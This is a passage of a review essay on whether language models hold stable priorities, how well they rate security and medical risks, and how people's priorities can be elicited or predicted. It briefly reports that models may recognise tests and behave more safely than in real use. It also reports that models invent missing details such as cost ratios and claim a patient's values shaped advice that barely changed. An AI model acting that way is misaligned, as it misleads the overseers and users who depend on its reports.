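A sign-in tool's cost ratio of one summarises what the tool does, and does not mean the tool believes break-ins and lockouts are equally bad. The ratio recovered from a language model may likewise be only a summary of its behaviour.

People usually expect a value to survive a change of wording and to agree roughly with what its holder says about it. The models do poorly by these standards. Adding a model's own probability estimate to a request changed its apparent priorities, and so did changing its level of reasoning. The models also often described their own cost ratios incorrectly. A model can take on another character on request, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that these characters can have radically different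 preferences.

The same paper contains evidence on the other side. A pattern in the internal activity of two open models tracked which tasks the models would choose, even as those preferences shifted between prompts and situations. So a model may contain something that works like a preference, although what it favours depends on the role the model is playing.

People also expect values to show in choices that affect the chooser, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work. More capable models made fewer circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The researchers use "preferences" only to describe behaviour and take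 no position on whether models experience anything.

When given two questions from an online forum and told to answer one, all 20 models tended to avoid requests for ethical judgements and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the study's estimates, models would choose a question with an unwelcome answer only about one time in seven over an otherwise similar question without that drawback. A security manager who asks whether a cherished project is too dangerous to continue is asking this kind of question. In ordinary use, however, the model cannot swap it for an easier one, and the experiment did not test whether models soften their answers to questions they would rather avoid.

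Humans would also fail some of these tests. Many of the security specialists who rated the same flaws twice changed their ratings within nine months, and people often describe their priorities inaccurately. Inconsistency alone is therefore a weak reason to deny that models have values. But people can also give reasons for a priority, consider objections and change their minds lastingly, and none of these experiments tested whether models can do the same.

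If a model's weighting leaves a patient at home with a dangerous illness, she is no better off because the weighting was only a pattern and not a settled value. The distinction matters more to someone who has to predict the model's next decision. A ratio measured in one hospital should hold in another if the model has a settled value, but if the ratio depends on the wording of the request, it has to be measured again for each new set of instructions. At present it is safer to assume that the ratio depends on the wording. A measured ratio describes a particular model, at a particular level of reasoning, answering a particular kind of request.

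### From written cases to real patients

All the medical studies described here used written cases or records, and real patients are harder to advise. The triage cases were complete, with symptoms and history in order and sometimes test results, and the instructions limited the model to that information. A frightened person leaves out details that a good adviser would ask about, such as whether the pain spreads to the arm. A model in ordinary use may ask too, but in the experiment it could only answer yes or no.

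Recent models can often recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters less in their experiments, because the models actually had to do the work they chose and no answer was obviously right. It matters more in tests of emergency triage, where the cautious answer is easy to guess, so a model that recognised the test might look safer than it is in everyday use.

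Other signs also suggest that choices in an experiment do not always carry over. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models agreed almost perfectly about the values they claimed but often acted differently. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried using models' measured preferences as rewards for better work and found no reliable effect.

The ChatGPT Health test gives some support to the use of written cases. Of the 18 configurations, GPT-5-mini with medium or high reasoning came closest to the service's published decisions, as would be expected if the service ran on that model. But the underlying model and the product still gave different advice on the same patients. If instructions and safeguards can change the weighting that much on identical text, a ratio published for the underlying model is a poor guide to a product built on it. A hospital would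 learn more by running its own past cases, with known outcomes and the original untidy notes, through the product it intends to buy.

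## How language models rate security risks

A hospital that tests a triage product on past patients usually knows which of them turned out to be seriously ill, but it gets much less feedback on its security decisions. If it leaves a flaw unpatched for a month and nobody attacks, it can't tell whether waiting was wise or lucky. Researchers who test language models on security risks have therefore mostly compared the models' answers with professionals' opinions or with answers that a public body has published. Neither standard includes the priorities of the organisation that will bear the risk, so a model could match either one perfectly and still give that organisation bad advice.

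### Similar patterns, lower scores

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, asked 50 professionals and five models to act as a security analyst at a medium-sized company that holds sensitive customer data. In the scenario, a partner firm needs access to the company's network and has answered 18 questions about its own security. Each question covers one of the CIS Controls, a list of recommended security practices from the Center for Internet Security. The raters scored each answer from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk).

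The researchers studied real questionnaires and made the partner's answers mostly reassuring, with a few weaknesses. The partner claims, for example, that its hardware inventory covers about 98% of its equipment. Its software inventory covers only 85%, and staff update it by hand. Each model rated the answers five times in separate conversations, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with the professionals' averages |
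|---|---|---|
| 50 professionals | 3.60 | |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| The five models averaged | 1.94 | 0.81 |

The models and the professionals tended to rate the same answers as riskier, but the models gave those answers lower scores. The correlation between the averaged models' ratings and the professionals' was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Much of the agreement comes from the incomplete software inventory, which both groups rated as the greatest risk. Without that question, the correlation falls to about 0.66.

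Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models systematically underestimate risk. That follows only if the professionals' average is right, and there are reasons to doubt it. Only 21 of the 50 worked in information security. Most of the others worked in areas such as infrastructure, software and data, and three were interns. Their ratings also varied widely. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was 2.44, larger than the gap of 1.66 between the models and the professionals. A professional one standard deviation below the average would have given a rating of about 1.2, lower than any model's average.

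Senior staff and specialists gave higher ratings than everyone else, averaging 3.87 compared with 3.12. The researchers' test found no significant difference between ChatGPT 5 and the less senior group, although they write that all the models differed from that group. Senior people may see dangers that others miss. For example, a firm that fills in its own security questionnaire has a reason to make its security look good. An analyst who has read many of these questionnaires may discount the answers, while a model may accept them as true. But senior staff may also give higher ratings because they expect to be blamed if something goes wrong.

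The ratings can't settle this, because each one combines how likely a breach is with how much it would matter. Raters learned from the instructions that the data were sensitive and that partners supported critical work, but not how much risk the company would accept, what a breach would cost or how badly the company needed this partner. The instructions also defined only the two ends of the scale. Two analysts who both put the chance of a breach at 5% could reasonably give ratings of 2 and 6, because each would have to guess the company's priorities.

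The instructions also did not link a score to an action. If the company rejected any partner with an average rating above 3, it would reject this partner based on the professionals' average but accept it based on any of the five models' averages. With a cut-off of 1 or 5, all of these averages would lead to the same decision. Whether the models' lower ratings are dangerous therefore depends on the cut-off, which nobody in the study had to choose.

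### Probabilities, quantities and rare disasters

Asking for the parts of a risk separately gives a clearer picture. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, wanted to know how much AI would help criminals who attack small companies with ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. They broke the expected yearly loss into four parts:

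number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these figures would change as AI became better at hacking, discussed their answers, then gave revised estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also estimated these changes, in the roles of five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. The people and the model both started from figures for attacks without AI.

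The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. These errors compound because the formula multiplies the parts. If a model's figures for attackers, attacks and damage are each half of the experts' figures, its expected loss is only an eighth of theirs, even if the probability of success is the same in both. In the study, the experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

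This is fairly encouraging for using language models to estimate probabilities, but agreement was easier to reach on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. Probabilities can't exceed 1, and shared starting figures leave less room to differ. The number of attackers has no fixed upper limit, and the human experts also disagreed more with one another about it.

The model also tended to leave out extreme outcomes. Murray and colleagues used it to make estimates for eight other kinds of attack, including espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. For these two, its figures implied that current AI would reduce expected losses. The researchers attribute this partly to estimates in which unreliable AI tools hinder attackers. The model's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the starting figures, which removed some of the rare, very expensive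 attacks that raise the average. An organisation that could survive many small breaches but not one huge one would need to watch for this, because the missing cases matter most to it.

Nobody knows the correct figures, so the comparison doesn't show whether the experts or the model came closer. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. One of the nine put a factor at a third of its starting value, apparently without considering that value. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They also measured all harm in dollars, so neither the experts nor the model had to judge how a lost dollar compares with a cancelled operation.

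### Advice that barely changes with the organisation

Pinto and colleagues described only one company, so their results don't show whether models adapt their ratings to whoever is asking. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) described three employers in *Prompting the Priorities*. They asked Gemini Flash 1.5, ChatGPT 4o-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3 Haiku to answer the four questions in CISA's version of SSVC for 384 real software flaws. A program then looked up the resulting action in CISA's decision tree. The researchers chose these models partly because they were cheap, and all four now have much stronger successors. They worded the request in 12 ways and ran each version three times, for a total of 165,888 queries.

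The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. These are the best scores that each model reached with any wording:

| Decision point | Gemini Flash 1.5 | ChatGPT 4o-mini | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Automatable | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
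| Mission and well-being | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Including worked examples that showed the reasoning in the request helped a lot with some of the factual questions. On exploitation, ChatGPT's score rose from 0.16 to 0.63 and Gemini's from 0.57 to 0.79. On mission and well-being, the same examples lowered Gemini's score from 0.40 to 0.33. Random guessing among the three possible answers would also score about 0.33 on that question, and only Gemini ever did better. The comparison with guessing is a little unfair to the models, because they could also answer "unknown" and lose marks for it.

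The low scores on mission and well-being are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because the researchers had to invent the right answers. For the other three questions, they used the answers in CISA's Vulnrichment data, which has none for mission and well-being. They told the models, in a single sentence, to assume they worked for one of three employers. The right answer for all 384 flaws was "high" for a country's only electricity generator, "medium" for a supermarket chain and "low" for a small town's leisure centre.

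But CISA's question is about the vulnerable component, and one organisation can have components of every kind. Under the researchers' scheme, a flaw in the program that displays the power company's canteen menu should be rated "high", while a flaw in the system that doses chlorine into the leisure centre's swimming pool should be rated "low", although an intruder could use it to injure swimmers. The models had no information about where any of the software was running, so "unknown" was the best answer to many of these questions. The instructions encouraged that answer when information was missing, but the scoring did not reward it. The program could not reach an outcome for nearly half of DeepSeek's sets of answers, and in some of those cases the model may have been right not to give a definite answer.

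Where the program did reach an outcome, the models overstated urgency much more often than they understated it. Gemini's answers led to the same action as the reference answers in 54% of cases, ChatGPT's in 28%, DeepSeek's in 21% and Claude's in 19%. Claude's led to a more urgent action in 64% of cases and a less urgent one in 2%. A program that always answered "Track", CISA's least urgent outcome, would have been correct in about 79% of cases but would have missed every flaw that needed prompt attention. The percentage of correct answers is therefore a poor measure on its own.

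Al Haddad and colleagues also published the outcomes for each employer, which are more revealing. The table shows the share of all cases, including those without an outcome, in which the answers led to anything more urgent than "Track".

| Source of the answers | Leisure centre | Supermarket chain | Power company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 3% | 8% | 51% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
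| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 34% | 36% |
| ChatGPT 4o-mini | 45% | 48% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 68% | 67% | 67% |

The reference answers place about sixteen times as many flaws above "Track" for the power company as for the leisure centre, while the models' answers hardly change with the employer. Gemini picked out too many flaws for the leisure centre and too few for the power company, so it would be misleading to call it either overcautious or careless. The way the invented employers were presented is partly responsible, since one sentence is easy to overlook beside a long technical record. Still, a model that had taken that sentence into account should have produced different results for the two employers.

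Some of the over-rating came from a mistake about what attackers are doing, not from priorities. In CISA's tree, a flaw can reach "Act", the most urgent outcome, only if attackers are already using it. Claude's answers led to "Act" in 62% of all cases, so Claude must have classified most of the flaws as already in use by attackers. Even for the power company, the reference answers led to "Act" in only 4% of cases. A customer could not fix this mistake by stating its priorities more clearly.

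### When the model has the documents

A real organisation could give a model much more information than one sentence about the employer. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built for a project on self-driving forestry machines. The companies involved could not send confidential documents to an outside service, so the researchers ran a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on their own computers. The model could search 33 documents, including project information and a completed risk assessment from the railway industry.

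Twelve safety and security experts spent 10 to 15 minutes using the assistant and judged a complete risk assessment it had written. None considered the assessment trustworthy, and eight thought parts of it were inaccurate. The numbers for potential damage and level of risk seemed arbitrary, and the reasons for them were often missing or made no sense to the experts.

The document was strongest on features that many systems share. Seven experts said that the likely attackers, the description of the main assets and some of the attack scenarios could have appeared in a real assessment for the project. But nine found important information missing, such as a description of the system and details of its hardware. The document listed general components, such as "vehicle", and gave little detail about what the machines in this project had to do. It treated a threat to the drone and a threat to the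 shuttle as separate problems, although the machines work together and one attack could affect both. It also did not name an owner for each asset, so a reader would not have known whom to ask about an asset's importance.

Even so, ten of the twelve said they would use the tool to support their work, and nine liked the idea of having it criticise an assessment that people had already written. One said a generic list can be useful because specialists sometimes overlook the obvious. Using an unreliable assistant this way is sensible because an expert who knows the forest and the machines can dismiss an irrelevant suggestion in seconds. A risk score given without reasons is much harder to check.

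The study measured opinions and did not test whether the tool improved assessments. Eleven of the experts worked for the same company. The model was also far weaker than those available today. A current one would probably make better use of the 33 documents, but it would still not find a priority that nobody had written down.

### Why one correction will not fix the ratings

A manager might raise every score a model gives after reading only the study of the partner questionnaire, or lower every score after reading only the study of the 384 flaws.

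| Study | Standard of comparison | How the models differed | What they knew about priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | Average of 50 professionals | Lower ratings | No risk appetite |
| Murray and colleagues | Nine experts | Similar probabilities, lower quantities | Harm counted in dollars |
| Al Haddad and colleagues | CISA's answers, plus invented mission values | Mostly more urgent actions | One sentence about the employer |
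| Gültekin and colleagues | Opinions of 12 experts | Risk figures seemed arbitrary | Project documents |

The studies used different models, scales and standards, so they don't show which difference reversed the result. The tone of the texts may have contributed. A partner's questionnaire is written to reassure, while a report of a software flaw lists the harm an attacker could do. A model that followed the tone of a text would give low ratings to the first and high ratings to the second. Researchers could test this by rewriting the same facts in a calmer or more alarming style and checking whether the ratings changed.

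Even within the questionnaire study, adding the same number of points to every rating would not correct the models' ratings. Adding 1.66 points would make their overall average equal to the professionals'. But the models rated the partner's yearly security training at 3.5, close to the professionals' 3.8, and its hardware inventory at 1.2, far below their 3.7. After the correction, the training rating would be 1.4 points too high and the inventory rating still 0.9 too low. The gap was smallest on staff training, an internal matter, which counts against Pinto and colleagues' suggestion that models understand external threats better than internal ones. They based that suggestion on the small gap on the question about suppliers.

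A hospital whose model ranks risks well could instead use past cases to set its own cut-off, as the triage researchers proposed for emergency patients. It would probably need separate cut-offs for infusion pumps and office laptops, because the models tested on the three employers hardly distinguished between settings.

*Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) criticises existing automated severity ratings for leaving out what the affected software does and how people use it, and presents a specialised language model that works from a fuller description of each flaw. This should improve the part of a rating that is the same for everybody, but the description can't show where a particular customer has installed the software.

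The review *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) makes a similar distinction between scoring a flaw in general and ranking it for a particular machine, arguing that the two tasks need different evidence. It also advises readers to treat reported accuracy as an upper limit, partly because many studies randomly split flaws into training and test sets. A model can then learn from later flaws and be tested on earlier ones, whereas an analyst needs it to assess new flaws using past data. The review calls for a public test that splits the data by date and for comparisons with the tools that security teams already use.

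Which model is best can depend on who is using it. *Seclens* (2026) tests how well models find flaws in code, then scores the results according to the needs of different users. A security researcher wants sound reasoning and complete evidence, while someone who lets a model work unsupervised needs it to recognise its limits and handle errors. The same model's score can differ by 31 points depending on whose needs set the weights. These weights affect only how the answers are scored, so the results don't show whether a model would change its advice if a user told it what mattered.

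To test that, researchers would need to keep the facts the same and change only the priorities. The three employers in the study of 384 flaws differed in both. A cleaner test could use the hospital group that runs the remote-support program only on its booking computers. The right outcome would be "Act" if the managers said booking must continue during any disruption, and "Attend" if they said staff could manage on paper for a few days.

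A model could fail this test by recommending the same action both times, which would mean it had ignored the managers' priorities. It could also fail by changing its estimate of whether attackers are using the flaw, as the small models described earlier changed their probabilities when someone mentioned costs. Some recent models in the emergency triage study followed a stated cost ratio closely, so they might do well here too. But they received the ratio as a number, and managers are more likely to describe their priorities in prose. A hospital could run this test itself on a few dozen old tickets, changing one sentence about its priorities each time.

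## Whether people's priorities can be elicited or predicted

A test like that is useful only if the managers would describe their priorities the same way next month. Psychologists have known for more than fifty years that people's answers can depend on the form of the question. This is a problem for anyone who asks people for their priorities, whether or not they use an AI system to do it.

### How the form of a question changes the answer

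Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students several pairs of imaginary bets, including this one:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

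This is called a preference reversal, and carelessness doesn't explain it. The opposite mistake, choosing the long shot and then asking more for the safe bet, was rare. The students also said they felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions and several chances to reconsider. Six of them reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals in Las Vegas too, which they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

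Their explanation is that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To set a price, people start from the prize, which is already in dollars, and lower it too little to allow for the odds. When choosing, they can compare the odds directly. One student said the long shot's worth to him changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

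A hospital manager's stated priorities for security spending could depend on how an analyst asks about them. Suppose one control reliably prevents small losses and another occasionally prevents a disaster. She may choose the first when asked which she would rather have, but give the second a bigger budget when asked how much each is worth. A tool that used her choices would then infer different priorities from one that used her valuations.

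Many psychologists concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of recalling one they already have. On this view, the question may partly shape a person's answer, so the hospital's true cost ratio may not exist until somebody asks about it. The 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic later appeared in the collection *The Construction of Preference*.

### Helping people form an answer

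Decision analysts, who help people structure difficult choices, can accept most of this. Their standard textbook is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Researchers still cite it in work on language models that ask about preferences, such as *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025). Decision analysts treat an unstable first answer as a reason to ask more carefully. They put the same trade-off to a person in several ways, show her where her answers conflict and let her decide which to change. She may end up with a preference she didn't have before, but she has examined it and can defend it.

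In interviews after the real-money experiment in their 1971 study, Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the inconsistency to 11 students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after the interviewer described how she could exploit them.

An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how someone with inconsistent preferences could be exploited. Three times, a student chose a bet that would almost certainly win 400 points over a long shot at 1,600 points. But his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safer bet. The interviewer could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safer bet, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points without playing either bet, and she could repeat the trades.

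Nine of the 11 students revised their answers when they saw the problem, while two refused and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings. The revisions are encouraging for decision analysts, but the interviewers pressed harder on anyone who resisted and did not check whether the new answers lasted. Some students may have changed their answers just to end the interview, and a manager who gives in to a persistent consultant has not necessarily discovered what she values either.

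Other evidence suggests that people's answers are far from arbitrary. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a survey in which about 2,000 Americans answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. They measured how far each person's answer was from the average answer to that question. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable between the two occasions, and the other 39% was noise. Patients' wishes about end-of-life care show a similar mixture. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues in which most patients' preferences stayed the same over time and as their health changed, while about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

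A hospital can therefore expect to learn something about its managers' real priorities by asking them, but it should ask in more than one way and ask again later.

### Relatives as predictors

Sometimes the person whose priorities matter can't be asked. A patient may be unconscious, or the manager who owns a risk may be on a flight when the alert arrives. Doctors usually ask a relative, or someone the patient has named, what the patient would have chosen.

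*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

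Part of the remaining 32% may be the patients' own inconsistency, since some would have answered differently on another day. Even so, a colleague who has worked with a manager for years shouldn't assume he knows her cost ratio. Shalowitz and colleagues also point out that relying on families may have benefits that don't depend on accuracy. A patient might prefer her husband to decide even if a stranger would guess better. This is a version of the argument from authority.

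### Statistical and personalised predictors

If relatives are wrong in a third of cases, a formula might do better. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* made an early proposal to predict a patient's choice from what the American public says about which states of health are acceptable. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they suggested large surveys to record people's treatment preferences and characteristics such as age, religion and education. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would probably want.

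Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group, even if the prediction is right. Someone who shares her neighbours' age and religion may have her own reasons for refusing a ventilator. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend an alternative they proposed earlier, a language model trained on material about the individual patient, such as her own writing. They have not yet completed and tested a prototype.

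In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built a simpler model. They used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third added the person's other preferences. All three predicted people's wishes better than their partners did, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%.

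In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues at Duke University report that GPT-4 predicted which of two cancer treatments a patient would choose with 70.5% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% when the model was given five of the patient's earlier choices to 64% when it was given ten, then levelled off. A conference abstract by some of the same researchers, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, describes a test on 50 synthetic patients whose answers the team had derived from real people's choices. Real patients may be harder to predict than synthetic ones, because they can get tired or change their minds about a treatment after talking to a friend.

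Accuracy of about 70% is close to what relatives achieve, but it doesn't show how much of that accuracy comes from information about the individual. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 65% of the time without any information about the patient.

### What is left after the average answer

Suppose forty managers' cost ratios average ten to one, and most lie between eight and twelve. A program that predicts ten for all of them will be close for most, but it can't identify the one manager who thinks the ratio should be three. Ahn and colleagues compared language models' predictions with the average of other people's answers to the same question, using four public datasets covering politics, psychology and economic choices. The average beat the language models on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales of 0 to 100.

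The researchers then subtracted the average answer to each question and checked how well the models predicted what remained. The predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the remaining variation, so the models missed most of what made one person's answers different from another's. The predictions were still better than chance, since they became almost worthless when the researchers matched them with the wrong people.

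More detail about each person helped a little. In one dataset, the figure rose from 0.1% with no description of the person to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a full record of earlier survey answers. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. In the two cases that allowed a before-and-after comparison, training a model on people's answers made it worse at predicting how individuals differed on particular questions.

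These results weaken one of the main reasons for optimism about personalised predictors. Earp and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues in which models built from long interviews reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Ahn and colleagues did not reanalyse that study, but they point out that it scored how well the models matched people's answers, not how well they predicted people's differences from the average. A model could therefore have done well partly by predicting what most people say. However, Ahn and colleagues tested surveys, not medical decisions, and their trained models had learned from many people's answers. A model trained only on one patient's letters and diaries might do better.

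For a hospital, the most useful comparison is between predicting a person's answer and having asked her before. Ahn and colleagues looked at the stable part of people's views on particular questions, excluding any general tendency to give high or low answers. The language model recovered about 10% of this stable part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes a related objection to personalised predictors. A model can make a well-founded prediction if the patient's digital record contains statements relevant to the decision, such as her views on risk or her religious reasons for refusing a treatment. But text that merely sounds like her is weak evidence of what she would choose. A model given all the hospital chief executive's emails may write convincingly in her style and still be unable to predict how many cancelled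 operations she would accept to close a flaw three days earlier.

Predictions are also hard to check when they matter most. Earp and colleagues note that an unconscious patient cannot confirm a prediction, and that a patient who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before. They recommend testing predictors on healthy people who can say what they would choose. They also discuss a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that avoids much of this difficulty. A model could draft a patient's instructions while she is well, and she could correct the draft before anyone needs it. A hospital could do the same for risk decisions by having a model draft the chief executive's priorities from past decisions and giving her an hour to change them. Her corrections would be better evidence of what she wants than the draft.

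### Stakeholders imagined by a model

Some researchers want models to represent whole groups of people. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) did this for three AI systems: one that helps decide whether a patient needs surgery, one that drives a car and one that blocks suspicious bank transactions. They asked GPT-4o to list people who would use each system or be affected by it. For the surgery system, it listed nine groups, including surgeons, nurses, patients and family members.

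The researchers then entered descriptions such as "surgeons using" the system into a second tool, which uses language models to match a description of an AI system with a catalogue of risks. They reworded each description in several ways and recorded a risk for a group only if the tool identified it in every version that produced any risks. They counted a conflict when a risk was on one group's list but not on another's.

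| System | Groups | Risks considered | Risks with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (about two-thirds) |
| Self-driving car | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Surgery decisions | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |

Yadav and colleagues used synthetic stakeholders, and no surgeon, patient or bank customer confirmed the results. They acknowledge in their limitations section that these stakeholders might not capture the complexity of real situations, and they leave feedback from real people to future work. The conflict rates therefore describe how the tool's output changed when the description named a different group, not how often surgeons and patients disagree.

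The counting method may also have produced some of the conflicts. If the tool missed a risk in just one rewording of the nurses' description, the risk disappeared from the nurses' list. It then counted as a conflict if any other group still had it, even though nothing about nurses explained the difference. Because one dissenting group is enough to create a conflict, adding groups can increase the number of conflicts but never reduce it.

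The method could still help a hospital prepare for a meeting. Its list of nine groups might remind the security team to invite somebody who speaks for patients, and a predicted conflict could give the attendees a question to start with. Using the list in place of the meeting would be a mistake, because the patients' representative might care most about something missing from the model's output.

### How often models ask

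A system without information about someone's priorities can avoid many of these problems by asking about them. In theory, a machine in an assistance game has an incentive to ask, but the language models in use were not necessarily built around such a game.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks that lacked some necessary information, along with a tool for asking the user questions. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. A model patching servers could have taken some of them offline by then.

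Newer models do not seem to ask many more questions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser, such as hiring a freelancer or planning a trip. Another language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each task in their own words and often left out a requirement. The models could ask up to five questions per task. In 3,330 runs they asked 609, fewer than one for every five runs, and only 24% of those questions were about a requirement the user had omitted.

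Models appear to guess often in other settings too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises two tests. In one, ten models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation. In the other, models tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. Users can easily spot an invented date in a booking, but they may never see an invented cost ratio, because they see only the recommendation.

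Most of these experiments were about facts and instructions, not values. The tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* had gaps such as unclear goals, unnamed data sources, missing background knowledge and unstated rules or thresholds. An unstated threshold is the most like an unstated priority, but a company's threshold may already be in a document that the user forgot to attach. PrefDisco, a test that Li and colleagues describe, comes closer to values because it gives each reasoning problem to ten imaginary people with different preferences. Models given five turns to ask questions asked an average of 1.42.

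### Whether the answers improve decisions

Making models ask more questions does not reliably help. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, the share of requirements it met for simulated users went from 43.4% to 42.1%. Showing it a profile of the user did not close the gap either. Some simulated users got worse results than the original instruction had produced. In about 60% of these cases, the models had worked on what the user asked for but got something wrong. Only 17% of these cases went wrong solely because the user had never mentioned a requirement.

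Some responses scored as failures may have served the user better. When GPT-6 Astra was required to ask a question about an instruction that was already complete, the simulated user sometimes answered with new conditions, and scores on tasks such as sending an email fell from 58% to 47%. Responses were still scored against the original instruction, so a model could lose marks for respecting a new condition. A benchmark designed this way can't fully measure whether asking about someone's wishes is worthwhile.

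Where the goal is unclear, asking looks more promising. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise the share of tasks that agents complete by about 15 percentage points. It would do much less to stop agents from breaking constraints. When background information was missing, clarification would narrow the gap in constraint violations by only 0.1 points, to 33.6 points. These figures are estimates, not results from agents that received answers. If they are right, they matter for security, where many priorities are constraints, such as never restarting an infusion pump while a patient is attached to it.

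The choice of questions also affects the results. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about missing details in software tasks, rewarding questions that were relevant and that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking questions more often either failed to improve the results or made them worse, partly because the answers added irrelevant material. It is unknown whether the same holds for questions about priorities, but managers will probably give less thought to their answers after several pointless questions.

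Even when people state their values clearly, the advice they get may change little. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave four models two medical cases, with and without a statement of what mattered to the patient. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time and nearly always reported that these had influenced their recommendation. But the recommended intensity of treatment moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations always moved in the direction the patient's values implied, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time.

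A small move in a recommendation may be right, because the medical facts may leave little room for preference, and nobody established how far each recommendation should have moved. A move in the wrong direction is harder to justify. The newer models that followed a numerical cost ratio in the triage study received a much more precise instruction, so a hospital may get better results by expressing its priorities as a number before giving them to a model.

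### What a security team could elicit in an hour

The hospital could start with the tool that locks suspicious accounts. It would need the security lead, the ward manager, the risk owner and someone who can speak for patients. Before any discussion, each of them would write down an answer to this question:

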